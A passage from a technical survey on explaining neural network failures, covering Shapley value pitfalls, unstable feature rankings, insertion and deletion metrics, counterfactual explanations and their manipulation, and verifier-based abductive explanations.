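- 1 with $x_1$ fixed at 1;
- 1.25 with $x_2$ fixed at 1;
- 1 with both fixed.

If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the average by 0.25, and if it comes second, it lowers it by 0.25, so its SHAP score is 0. Feature $x_2$ raises the average by 0.5 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. Changing $x_1$ always changes this output, while changing $x_2$ has no effect on it, but a reader would naturally conclude from the scores that only $x_2$ mattered.

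*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model with a bounded rate of change where the same thing happens. It is still unclear how common such functions are among trained models.

Whether these examples refute Shapley values depends on how one interprets the scores. The output at (1, 1) is 0.25 above average, and SHAP splits this difference among the features using a rule that also considers inputs with $x_1 = 0$, where $x_2$ has a large effect. The scores are correct as a split of the difference, but misleading as an explanation of what keeps the output at 1, which is probably what someone investigating a failure wants to know.

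In Sarpong and Commey's terms, the unstated choice here is the value function. Létoffé and colleagues propose a different one, which is 1 when a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. They compared their tool with SHAP on eleven datasets by measuring how far the top five features overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, but below 0.5 on eight of the eleven datasets and about 0 on images of digits. However, the tool checked the guarantee only on a sample of inputs in these experiments. A set of features that passed this check may not guarantee the prediction on every input, so these scores could be wrong.

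### Rankings that change with retraining

Even if attributions were perfect for every individual model, retraining could change them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have three properties at once when some features are strongly correlated:

- Faithful: whenever a model's attribution gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts it higher.
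- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom above.)

Suppose two sensors give nearly identical readings. One training run produces a network that relies mostly on the first, and another run with a different random seed produces an equally accurate network that relies mostly on the second. A complete ranking has to put one sensor ahead of the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both networks, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them. This proof assumes only that such a pair of models exists, and Caraker and colleagues verified it in Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument.

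The assumption often seems to hold. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had feature rankings that were unstable across training runs. The order of two interchangeable features is effectively random. According to the survey, the principal reason given on a loan rejection notice could therefore depend on the random seed.

This theorem is about many equally good models, whereas an investigation usually concerns one. For a single fixed network, the conflict disappears, because sorting the features by score gives a ranking that is faithful and is complete except for exact ties. "Faithful" here means only that the ranking agrees with the attribution scores, so if the scores are misleading, as in the examples above, a faithful ranking will be too.

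Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting ties between interchangeable features and averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models, which reduced reversals to below 1%. This is sensible for a researcher who wants to know which features carry information about the outcome. But it could mislead someone trying to explain a particular failure, because the network that failed may depend entirely on one faulty sensor, while the average divides the credit equally between that sensor and an interchangeable one. The instability matters again once engineers retrain the network to fix the failure, since the new network may depend on different features.

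### Insertion and deletion scores

When the theory doesn't settle which attribution to trust, researchers usually compare methods by experiment. For images, the standard tests are insertion and deletion. Both rank the pixels by score and replace some of them with a reference such as a plain colour. Deletion replaces the highest-scoring pixels, and insertion keeps those and replaces the lowest-scoring ones. If $s$ is the network's confidence in the class, $q$ runs over $k$ different fractions of the pixels, and $x^{\text{top } q}$ and $x^{\text{bottom } q}$ are the images with the highest- or lowest-scoring fraction replaced, the scores are

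$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_q s\big(x^{\text{top } q}\big) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_q s\big(x^{\text{bottom } q}\big).$$

A good attribution should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. These tests closely resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency averaged over rationales of several sizes.

Kavak and Wachinger used deletion and insertion scores to measure how much the baseline matters. Averaged over three image datasets and two networks, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline had a deletion score of 0.26 and an insertion score of 0.28. Averaging its results over 16 baselines of random noise improved these to 0.09 and 0.46. The networks and the straight-line path were the same, so the improvement came from the change of baseline and the averaging. Kavak and Wachinger also found that curved paths produced by large generative models had no consistent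 benefit over straight lines, although other researchers had credited such paths with similar gains.

This doesn't prove that noise is the right baseline. The tests replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is probably much closer to the average of the noise than to black. A baseline may therefore score better partly because it resembles the replacement colour.

Altering images causes a more general problem. When an evaluator paints over half of a photograph, as when they blank out a word in a text, the network may be reacting to an unfamiliar input rather than to the loss of information. The resulting scores also depend on what the evaluator chose as a replacement. Sarpong and Commey list such unrealistic inputs among the common causes of failure in attribution methods themselves.

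The two scores can also conflict. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and Mcmillan, 2025) tested eleven existing methods on a ResNet50 network with photographs from ImageNet. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score, 0.065, and the worst insertion score, 0.154. Replacing the scattered pixels that a pixel-level attribution ranks highest can destroy the network's confidence, but those pixels alone aren't enough for the network to recognise anything.

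Zhang and Mcmillan then used an algorithm to optimise these scores directly. They focused on insertion, searching for the pixels that keep the network's confidence as high as possible at each fraction. This produced an insertion score of 0.849 on the same network, where the previous best was 0.566, but a worse deletion score than any existing method. The resulting maps looked like noise. When the researchers gave the algorithm all-black images, which contain nothing to explain, it still produced an attribution for 93% to 98% of them, depending on the network.

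A likely reason is that the algorithm can create patterns the network recognises by choosing where to blend the image with a plain colour. High confidence then reflects what the mask added rather than what was in the original image.

Zhang and Mcmillan looked at the activity of units inside the network. If an explanation has picked out the pixels that the network used, keeping only those pixels should leave most of this activity unchanged. In the last layer of feature detectors in a network called VGG16, the unconstrained algorithm changed the activity about 6.6 times as much as a version that discouraged such changes. The network seemed to reach the same answer on the altered images by a different internal process.

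They therefore added constraints on the internal activity. One version prevents the algorithm from switching on units that were off for the original image. On ResNet50, this version had an insertion score of 0.626 and a deletion score of 0.093, and it produced attributions for only 0.1% of black images. Its insertion score is well below the 0.849 achieved without constraints, but still better than that of every existing method in the comparison.

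Checking internal activity provides some of the evidence about the network's reasoning process that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for. But similar activity is only indirect evidence that the process is the same, as Zhang and Mcmillan acknowledge. Activity can change a lot in units that don't influence the answer, and a small change in a few important units can completely alter the computation. Zhang and Mcmillan also tested only convolutional networks, so it is unclear whether the same constraints would help with other designs.

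## What does a counterfactual explanation show about a failure?

A counterfactual explanation describes what would happen if the input changed in one particular way, which an attribution leaves the reader to work out. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form of explanation for people affected by automated decisions. In the paper's example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. The applicant can understand this without knowing anything about the network's weights, so the bank can keep them secret.

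People are likely to read three claims into a counterfactual for a failure: that the change clears the failure flag, that no smaller change would, and that the changed features caused the failure. Running the network once on the changed input can check that the flag clears. Ruling out smaller changes takes a solver or a verifier, and even that doesn't show that the changed features caused the failure.

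### Setting up the search

Let $x$ be the input with the flagged output, and let $d(x, x')$ measure the distance to another input $x'$. With $O$ as the set of flagged outputs and $C$ as the domain, the problem is

$$\min_{x' \in C} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \notin O.$$

Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so Wachter and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. They choose a target output $t$ and use gradient descent to minimise

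$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - t\big)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target.

The two-sensor network shows why $\lambda$ has to rise. At (0.9, 0.9) its output is 0.8, and outputs of 0.5 or more are flagged. Suppose the target is 0.4 and the distance is the sum of the squared changes. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalised search lowers each reading by 0.13, which leaves the output at 0.53, still flagged. With $\lambda = 10$, it lowers each reading by 0.19, and the output falls to 0.42. Lowering each reading by just over 0.15 would have been enough, but the search went further because the target was lower than it needed to be.

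The answer also depends heavily on the distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With squared distance, the search suggested a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on a four-point scale, and an exam score of 20.6. Once they had scaled each feature by how much it varies, the suggestion became 2.9 and 34.1. As a default they recommend

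$$d(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{\mathrm{MAD}_j},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_j$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature $j$ from its median. Sums of absolute changes tend to leave most features alone, so the result is easier to read.

To explain a failure with a counterfactual, someone also has to decide which outputs would count as fixing it. Suppose a network reads a stop sign as a 60 kph sign, and the specification flags only that reading. The nearest unflagged image may be one that the network reads as "no passing", which is still wrong. Requiring the reading "stop" avoids this, but the nearest qualifying image is then at least as far away, because fewer images qualify. However, the correct output for the original input $x$ isn't always correct for the counterfactual $x'$. If the input is the state of an aircraft, for example, changing the state can change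 which action is right.

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, also object to treating all alternative labels alike, since mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is much more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. They let the user choose the label that matters, but they then verify an "even if" statement about changes that do not flip the decision.

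### Checking that the flag clears, and that nothing closer would do

A counterfactual is valid if it clears the flag. One can check this by running the deployed system on it, so the rounding errors that complicate formal proofs don't matter.

Gradient descent doesn't guarantee that $x'$ is the nearest unflagged input, because it can settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than its immediate surroundings but worse than some point further off. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result. This helps, but every run could still miss a nearer unflagged input.

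Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, obtained a proof by treating the counterfactuals for a yes-or-no decision as the preimage of the opposite decision. Their method, MACE, uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution:

1. Write the network as a formula. A ReLU with input $z$ becomes "either $z \ge 0$ and the output is $z$, or $z < 0$ and the output is 0".
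2. Add the conditions that the decision changes and that $x'$ lies within a distance $\delta$ of $x$.
3. Ask the solver for a solution. If it finds one, that is a valid counterfactual, and $\delta$ can shrink. If it proves that there is none, every counterfactual lies further away than $\delta$, so $\delta$ has to grow.
4. Halve the remaining range of distances and repeat until it is narrow enough.

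The method returns a counterfactual and a certified lower bound on the distance to any counterfactual. Greater accuracy takes few extra calls to the solver. About 10 halvings narrow the range to a thousandth of its original width, and 17 to a hundred-thousandth.

Each call can be slow, though. Karimi and colleagues tested a network with only two hidden layers of ten units on three datasets about income, credit and reoffending. The average time for one counterfactual ranged from 59 seconds to more than twelve hours, depending on the dataset, the distance and the accuracy. They describe the range as one minute to three hours, but the averages they list go up to 44,470 seconds. On the income data, MACE's counterfactuals were on average 93% closer than those from a simple lookup of the closest example in the dataset with the desired decision, when distance meant the sum of the changes. On the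 reoffending data they were only 3% closer.

Mixed-integer programming, the starting point of INVPROP's derivation, can also state the problem exactly. In *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023) credit Mohammadi and colleagues (2021) with using it to find counterfactuals that are guaranteed to be valid.

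MACE's running times reflect a general-purpose solver from 2019. Step 3 is the same problem as checking a network's robustness, so a neural network verifier can replace the solver. Verifiers have since handled much larger networks, such as the object detector in the INVPROP experiments, though they could not resolve every instance. If a verifier stops partway through the search, the user has a proven lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual and a valid counterfactual farther away, with a gap between the two distances.

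### What the changed features do and don't show

Suppose $x'$ is the nearest unflagged input, and the distance is the sum of the changes to separate features. Undoing any one of the changes gives an input closer to $x$, so that input must be flagged if it is in the domain. Each change is therefore necessary, given the others. This is why, for suitable distances, a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, as Wachter and colleagues point out.

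The argument fails if $x'$ isn't the nearest counterfactual, because the search may have changed features that made no difference. You can easily test for such features without a solver by undoing the changes one at a time and running the network after each. This takes one run per changed feature.

A feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may still affect the network's output. In the law school experiment, with race limited to the two values in the data, the counterfactuals changed black students' race to white but left white students' race unchanged. Someone who saw only a white student's counterfactual could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network ignored race.

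A necessary change also doesn't identify what went wrong. Suppose the second sensor is broken and should have read 0.3 instead of 0.9. With the correct reading, the two-sensor network would have given a harmless 0.2. Lowering the first reading from 0.9 to 0.59 also clears the flag, and no counterfactual is much nearer in absolute distance. This counterfactual describes the network correctly, but it would lead an engineer to inspect the healthy sensor. The search also changes only the input and keeps the network fixed, so it can't show that the fault lies in the training data or the weights.

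### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Finding one is nearly the same problem as finding a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues call the output of DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, "a counterfactual by a different name".

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the two are when the score is linear near the input, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, and the decision changes where the score is zero. DeepFool makes the smallest change that reaches this boundary. The penalised search with squared distance has a formula of the same shape:

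$$\delta_{\text{DeepFool}} = \frac{-f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w \qquad\qquad \delta_{\text{search}} = \frac{t - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2 + 1/\lambda}\, w$$

Both move the input in the direction of $w$. With a target of $t = 0$, the search stops slightly short of the boundary, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches DeepFool's answer. (The paper gives a finite weight at which the two are supposed to be equal, but by its own formula they agree only in the limit.)

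Real networks are only roughly linear near an input, so Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on data about income and reoffending. They ranked the features by how each method changed them and measured the correlation between rankings. For neural networks, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.97 between the penalised search and two gradient-based attacks. It was 0.98 and 1.00 between a counterfactual method and an attack that both used a generative model to keep the input realistic, but only 0.63 to 0.74 between methods with a generative model and methods without one. The rankings therefore depended more on whether a method used a generative model than on whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

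Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactuals and adversarial attacks are formally equivalent, and attribute the difference to what the changes mean to people. People can understand "if the income had been £45,000", but a change of one part in two hundred to each of ten thousand pixels means nothing to them, even if it clears the flag. Browne and Swift think that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret the networks' hidden layers. Wachter and colleagues said that more research was needed before anyone could rely on counterfactuals for images.

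An imperceptible change that clears a flag shows that the failing input lies very close to the edge of the preimage, but it doesn't explain what in the picture led to the failure.

### Realistic for whom?

The usual way to avoid meaningless changes is to search only realistic inputs. REVISE first trains a generative model on the data to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic input. It then searches for a counterfactual by varying those numbers instead of the input's features.

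Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that the result may describe the generative model as much as the network being explained. They trained a digit classifier with an accuracy above 90% and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The penalised search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method designed to minimise the classifier's uncertainty returned something that looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned a much more plausible 7. The classifier classified all three as 7s with very high probability, so validity gave no reason to prefer any of them.

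A generative model can produce misleading counterfactuals. In the earlier example of the network $f(x) = x_1$, the two sensors always agree. A generative model that has learned this will produce only inputs with equal readings. Starting from a flagged (0.9, 0.9), it can clear the flag only by lowering both readings. The counterfactual is valid and realistic, but lowering the second reading has no effect on the output. Undoing the changes one at a time would reveal this.

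Altmeyer and colleagues propose that a faithful counterfactual should be typical of what the network itself has learned about the target class. They use the network's raw score for class $y$ to define an energy, $E(x \mid y) = -\text{score}_y(x)$, and treat inputs with low energy as typical. Their method, ECCCo, minimises

$$L(x', y) + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, E(x' \mid y) + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x'),$$

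where $L$ penalises outputs other than the target class and $\Omega$ is larger when the network is uncertain about $x'$. To measure faithfulness, they generate inputs by a random walk that drifts towards low energy, then compute the counterfactual's average distance from these samples. They measure plausibility the same way, with real examples of the target class in place of the samples. The table gives their results for data on Californian house prices, where lower is better in both columns.

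| Network | Method | Distance from the network's own samples | Distance from real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Penalised search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | **0.58** |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | **3.69** | 1.94 |
| Also trained to generate data | Penalised search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Also trained to generate data | REVISE | **1.39** | **0.59** |
| Also trained to generate data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

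For the ordinary network, which is a small group of networks whose predictions are combined, ECCCo's counterfactuals are the closest to the network's own samples but the furthest from real data. This conflict between faithfulness and plausibility nearly disappears when the network has also been trained to learn what realistic inputs look like. The result supports the paper's claim that an implausible counterfactual can be an accurate sign of a poor model, and that using a generative model would hide this sign.

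The measure favours ECCCo, because ECCCo minimises energy and the samples are inputs with low energy. More seriously, a classifier's predictions don't determine its energies. Adding the same amount to the raw scores of all classes leaves every predicted probability unchanged, and the amount can vary from input to input. Two networks could therefore give the same probabilities for every input but have very different energies, and a counterfactual could count as faithful to one and unfaithful to the other. Ordinary classifier training doesn't establish which energies are right. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that the measure depends on the choice of distance and needs access to the network's gradients.

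Which kind of counterfactual is better depends on the reader. A loan applicant needs a realistic one, because they can't act on an impossible suggestion. An engineer looking for defects should probably see the unrestricted one too, since a search limited to realistic counterfactuals can miss the strange behaviour that needs fixing.

### Pockets with no training data

A model gives an output for every input, including inputs unlike any it was trained on, and a counterfactual can be one of those inputs. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing a decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region with no such example. They compare this to giving a doctor an explanation that isn't based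 on any existing medical case.

To look for such pockets around an input, they find the nearest correctly classified training example of another class and draw thousands of random points within that distance. They keep the points that the model gives the other label and link those that lie close together into clusters. If a cluster doesn't contain a training example, they widen the search to see whether it connects to one, and if it never does, the cluster is unjustified.

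Between 29% and 81% of test inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, depending on the dataset and the model. A search may still return a justified one. On the reoffending data, where 81% of inputs were affected, an average of 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing search methods on the inputs where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Of the counterfactuals returned, 94% to 98% were justified on the reoffending data and 67% to 83% on an artificial dataset. The lowest figure they report, 63%, comes from a small dataset of iris flowers. It is hard to reconcile with the average unjustified share of 0.05% they give for the same data.

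These models were random forests and support vector machines with few input features, so the rates are weak evidence about neural networks. Connection to a training example is also a weak requirement, because the path can be long and winding. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples also meet this requirement.

An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model, and the small unflagged pocket it reveals inside a large flagged region may be the most interesting finding to an engineer. But acting on it is dangerous, because an operator who moves a system into that pocket is relying on an accident of training to keep it safe.

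### Models that mislead the search

Gradient descent can stop at a distant local minimum, and someone who controls the training can make this happen deliberately. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) imagined a company whose auditor uses counterfactuals to check whether two groups have to make equally large changes to get a good outcome. They trained networks to pass this audit while keeping an easier way for one group to get a good outcome. In their illustration, the search finds a much easier set of changes for a male loan applicant if his age is first changed by half a year.

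The strongest result came from a dataset of American communities classified by their level of violent crime. With the penalised search, the average distance to a counterfactual was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the non-protected group, so the network looked fair. But when a small fixed change was added to the non-protected group's inputs before the search, the search found counterfactuals only 1.76 away from the original inputs. These were also valid for the original inputs, so the ordinary search had missed counterfactuals 20 times closer. The network's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary network. Across four search methods and two datasets, the added change led to counterfactuals that were 1.8 to 20.1 times closer.

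On the crime data, the misleading counterfactuals from the two search methods were only slightly less realistic than those of an ordinary network, so checking for realism would probably not have revealed the manipulation.

Slack and colleagues tried several defences against the strongest attack. Starting the search from a noisy copy of the input cut the factor to 1.2, and the manipulated network's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Letting the search change fewer features also helped. Using a smaller network helped too, but reduced accuracy from about 80% to 72%. The attacker must know which search the auditor will use, which is realistic when audit procedures are public.

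A certified lower bound on the distance would defeat the deception outright, and Slack and colleagues list optimality guarantees among the field's needs. They did not attack MACE's kind of search. But their networks had four layers of 200 units, while MACE sometimes needed hours for networks with two layers of ten. For networks as large as theirs, an auditor would need a faster verifier or have to accept a looser bound.

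The same weakness matters even when there is no fraud. An investigator might use the distance to the nearest counterfactual to judge how robust a bad output is to changes in the input. If the search stops too early, a failure that a tiny change would fix will seem to need a large one.

### Many answers to one question

Even a perfect search can find several equally good answers. In the two-sensor network, any combination of reductions that adds up to just over 0.3 clears the flag. Measured by absolute distance, lowering only the first reading, only the second, or both by half as much gives inputs equally near the original. The equal split is nearest by squared distance, but not by the number of features changed, since lowering one reading is enough.

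In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a model predicts that a borrower who paid $40 of his last bill of $370 will default. Their method, MACE, found that the prediction would change if he had paid $1,448 with almost the same bill, if he had had no bill and paid $1,241, or if he had had no bill, paid $390 and had a graduate degree. All three counterfactuals are true of the model, but a person shown only one would get a very different idea of what the model responds to, depending on which one it was.

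The choice of distance can also determine whether the nearest counterfactual changes a sensitive feature. For a random forest that predicts income, the nearest counterfactual changed the person's age in 84% of cases when distance was measured as the largest single change, but in 13% when it was measured as the number of changed features. When distance was measured as the sum of the changes, forbidding changes to age doubled the average distance for the people affected.

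Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several varied counterfactuals, and MACE can do this by requiring each new one to differ from all the previous ones. This reduces the risk that one arbitrary answer will mislead the reader. But a few counterfactuals can't describe the whole set of unflagged inputs, and there is no natural point at which to stop generating more.

### Answers that lapse after retraining

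A nearest counterfactual lies at the decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary can invalidate it. Jiang and colleagues describe a customer who raises her salary by the $6,000 that the bank suggested. The bank has retrained its model in the meantime and still refuses the loan, for which it might be legally liable.

They address this by requiring the counterfactual to work for every network whose weights and constants $\theta'$ lie close to the current ones, $\theta$:

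$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{\theta'}(x') \notin O \;\text{ whenever }\; \lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert_\infty \le \delta$$

The condition means that no single parameter changes by more than $\delta$. Suppose retraining could change each input weight of the two-sensor network, and the constant inside its unit, by up to 0.05. In the worst case the output becomes $1.05(x_1 + x_2) - 0.95$. To keep this below 0.5, the readings must add up to less than 1.38 instead of 1.5. The distance from (0.9, 0.9) grows from 0.30 to 0.42, so the guarantee requires a 40% larger change.

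For larger networks, the algorithm of Jiang and colleagues, PROPLACE, begins with training examples that already keep the desired label under all the permitted changes. It restricts the search to the region spanned by the nearest of these examples and the original input, which also helps to keep the answer realistic. It then alternates between two mixed-integer problems:

1. Find the nearest input in the region that works for every network on a list. At the start, the list contains only the current network.
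2. Among all the permitted networks, find the one for which this input fails by the widest margin. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 1. If the input works for all of them, stop.

Jiang and colleagues prove that this process ends with a robust counterfactual if the region meets certain conditions. PROPLACE scored best on robustness and plausibility in a comparison with six earlier methods on four datasets.

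The guarantee covers only networks with the same architecture whose parameters each change by at most $\delta$. Retraining on new data can exceed this limit, and someone has to guess a suitable $\delta$ in advance. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proves that computing robustness exactly is NP-complete for what the literature calls plausible model shifts. It also provides estimates that hold with a high, stated probability for any type of network.

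A robust counterfactual is useful to an operator who needs advice that will still work after the next update, but it describes the failed network less accurately. In the two-sensor case, the flag clears at a distance of just over 0.30, but someone who saw only the robust counterfactual would think the distance was 0.42.

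## Can a verifier give single-input explanations a guarantee?

Most attributions and counterfactuals give no guarantee about untested inputs. MACE was an exception because its solver could prove that no counterfactual lay within a certain distance of the input. Abductive explanations use the same kind of proof to show that fixing a few features at their current values guarantees the output.

### Sufficient features

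Let $x$ be an input with a flagged output, and let $A$ be a set of its features. The set is sufficient if every input in the domain that agrees with $x$ on those features is flagged too:

$$\text{for every } x' \in C: \quad x'_A = x_A \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') \in O$$

An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, so leaving out any one feature breaks the guarantee. Sufficiency here is much stricter than in the measure of DeYoung and colleagues, which tests only one altered input. Most researchers use abductive explanations to explain a classifier's label, so $O$ contains every output with that label, whether or not the label is correct.

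Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, give an example with three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden ReLUs. Working through the ReLUs shows that the network chooses label 1 exactly when

$$4x_2 \le 6x_1 + 5x_3.$$

At the input (1, 1, 3) the left side is 4 and the right side is 21, so the label is 1. If we hold $x_1$ at 1 and $x_3$ at 3, the right side stays at 21 and the left side can't exceed 16, so these two features are sufficient. Neither is sufficient alone. With only $x_3$ held, for example, the input (0, 4, 3) gives 16 on the left and 15 on the right, and the label changes.

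So $\{x_1, x_3\}$ is an abductive explanation, but $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ are too, which means even this small network has three correct explanations for one output.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard algorithm needs only a verifier and a list of the features in some order:

1. Hold every feature at its present value. This set is trivially sufficient.
2. Free the next feature on the list, along with any that are already free, and ask the verifier whether every resulting input is still flagged.
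3. If the verifier proves this, leave the feature free. If it finds an unflagged input, hold the feature again for good.
4. Continue to the end of the list.

One pass is enough to make the result minimal. Freeing more features only adds inputs, so an unflagged input found early in the run is still included at the end.

The order of the list determines which explanation results. In the three-input example, starting with $x_1$ gives $\{x_2, x_3\}$, and starting with $x_2$ gives $\{x_1, x_3\}$.

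*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) points out that a digit image of 784 pixels takes 784 calls to the verifier, and that each call is an NP-complete problem. As with computed regions, the proof applies to the network as modelled, which may differ slightly from the one that runs.

### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that we can change to clear the flag while holding all the others fixed. It resembles a counterfactual without the new feature values. Whenever the verifier finds an unflagged input in step 3, that input is a counterfactual, and the features that differ from $x$ include at least one contrastive explanation.

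Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set in the collection. Every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

If a set $A$ is sufficient, freeing features outside $A$ cannot clear the flag while $A$ is held. No contrastive explanation can therefore lie entirely outside $A$, so $A$ hits every one. If $A$ is not sufficient, freeing everything outside it can clear the flag, so some contrastive explanation lies entirely outside $A$, and $A$ misses it. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every contrastive explanation, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the minimal contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets.

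In the two-sensor network at (0.9, 0.9), lowering either reading far enough clears the flag, so $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ are both contrastive explanations. The only set that shares an element with both is $\{x_1, x_2\}$, which is the only abductive explanation. An engineer can conclude from the abductive explanation that both high readings were needed for the failure, or from the contrastive ones that correcting either reading would have prevented it.

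More generally, if changing a feature alone can clear the flag, that feature belongs to every abductive explanation. Finding these features takes one verifier call per feature, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which features are checked.

### Guarantees within a distance

For images, requiring the prediction to hold for all values of the free pixels is usually too strict, because those pixels could be changed to show a different digit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn that the resulting explanations may be too coarse to be useful. Most current methods therefore let each free feature change by at most $\varepsilon$ from its original value.

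This gives a weaker guarantee, because it says nothing about inputs farther away. A set that is sufficient over the whole domain is sufficient for every $\varepsilon$, but a set that is sufficient for a small $\varepsilon$ may fail for a larger one. The explanation for the two-sensor network's flag at (0.9, 0.9) changes twice as $\varepsilon$ grows:

- Up to 0.15, no feature has to be held, because the readings still add up to at least 1.5 even if both fall.
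- Between 0.15 and 0.3, holding either reading is enough.
- Above 0.3, both have to be held.

Readers told that "the first sensor's value is enough to guarantee the flag" also need to know that this was proved for $\varepsilon = 0.2$, because the flag clears if the second reading drops to 0.5.

Some published values of $\varepsilon$ are very small. Bassan and colleagues used 0.001 for one network that classifies colour photographs because the network was not very robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores them in steps of about 0.004, so it could not hold any other image within 0.001 of the original. The proof is still correct, but the other inputs it covers are ones that a camera would never produce.

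### Making the proofs practical

VeriX+, the method of Wu and colleagues, improves on the one-at-a-time algorithm in three ways. First, it bounds how far the predicted label's score could fall if each pixel varied alone, and starts with the pixels whose bounds are smallest, which usually leaves fewer pixels to hold fixed at the end. Second, it tries to free pixels in large batches and splits a batch only when the proof fails. Third, it checks the most likely alternative labels first, so that a failed proof ends sooner. On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, these changes reduced the average explanation from 569 of 1,024 pixels to 356, and the average time from 1,898 seconds to 251.

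The networks in those experiments had only about 20 ReLUs each. Bassan and colleagues handle larger networks by shrinking them. They merge units that behave similarly and add error bounds, so the small network's output range is certain to contain the original output. Any set of features that is sufficient for the small network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the algorithm runs the original network on the counterexample. If the label changes there too, the feature has to be held fixed. Otherwise, the counterexample is an artefact of the merging, and the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries again.

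In a toy network, holding the third input fixed is enough to guarantee label 2. With all three hidden units merged, the score for label 1 can range from 4 to 28 and the score for label 2 from 17 to 59. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. With only two units merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap, so the proof succeeds. On three image classifiers, the method took 36% to 56% less time than running the same verifier on the full network. If it runs to completion, it returns the same explanation as the full-network run.

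When the verifier can't reach an answer, the usual algorithm holds the feature fixed. This is safe, but the result may no longer be minimal. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) tests this algorithm on digit images and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs. It took almost four hours per image and held 452 of the 784 pixels fixed. It found no counterexamples, so it held all 452 because the verifier couldn't reach an answer.

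The paper's method, FaVeX, sorts the pixels into three groups: those the verifier has proved it can free, those where it found a counterexample, and those it could not resolve. It keeps the unresolved pixels free while it tests the rest, so the search for counterexamples covers a much larger space. It also saves time by starting each search from the previous result. For the same network it held 457 pixels, but it found counterexamples for 207 of them and took 74 minutes.

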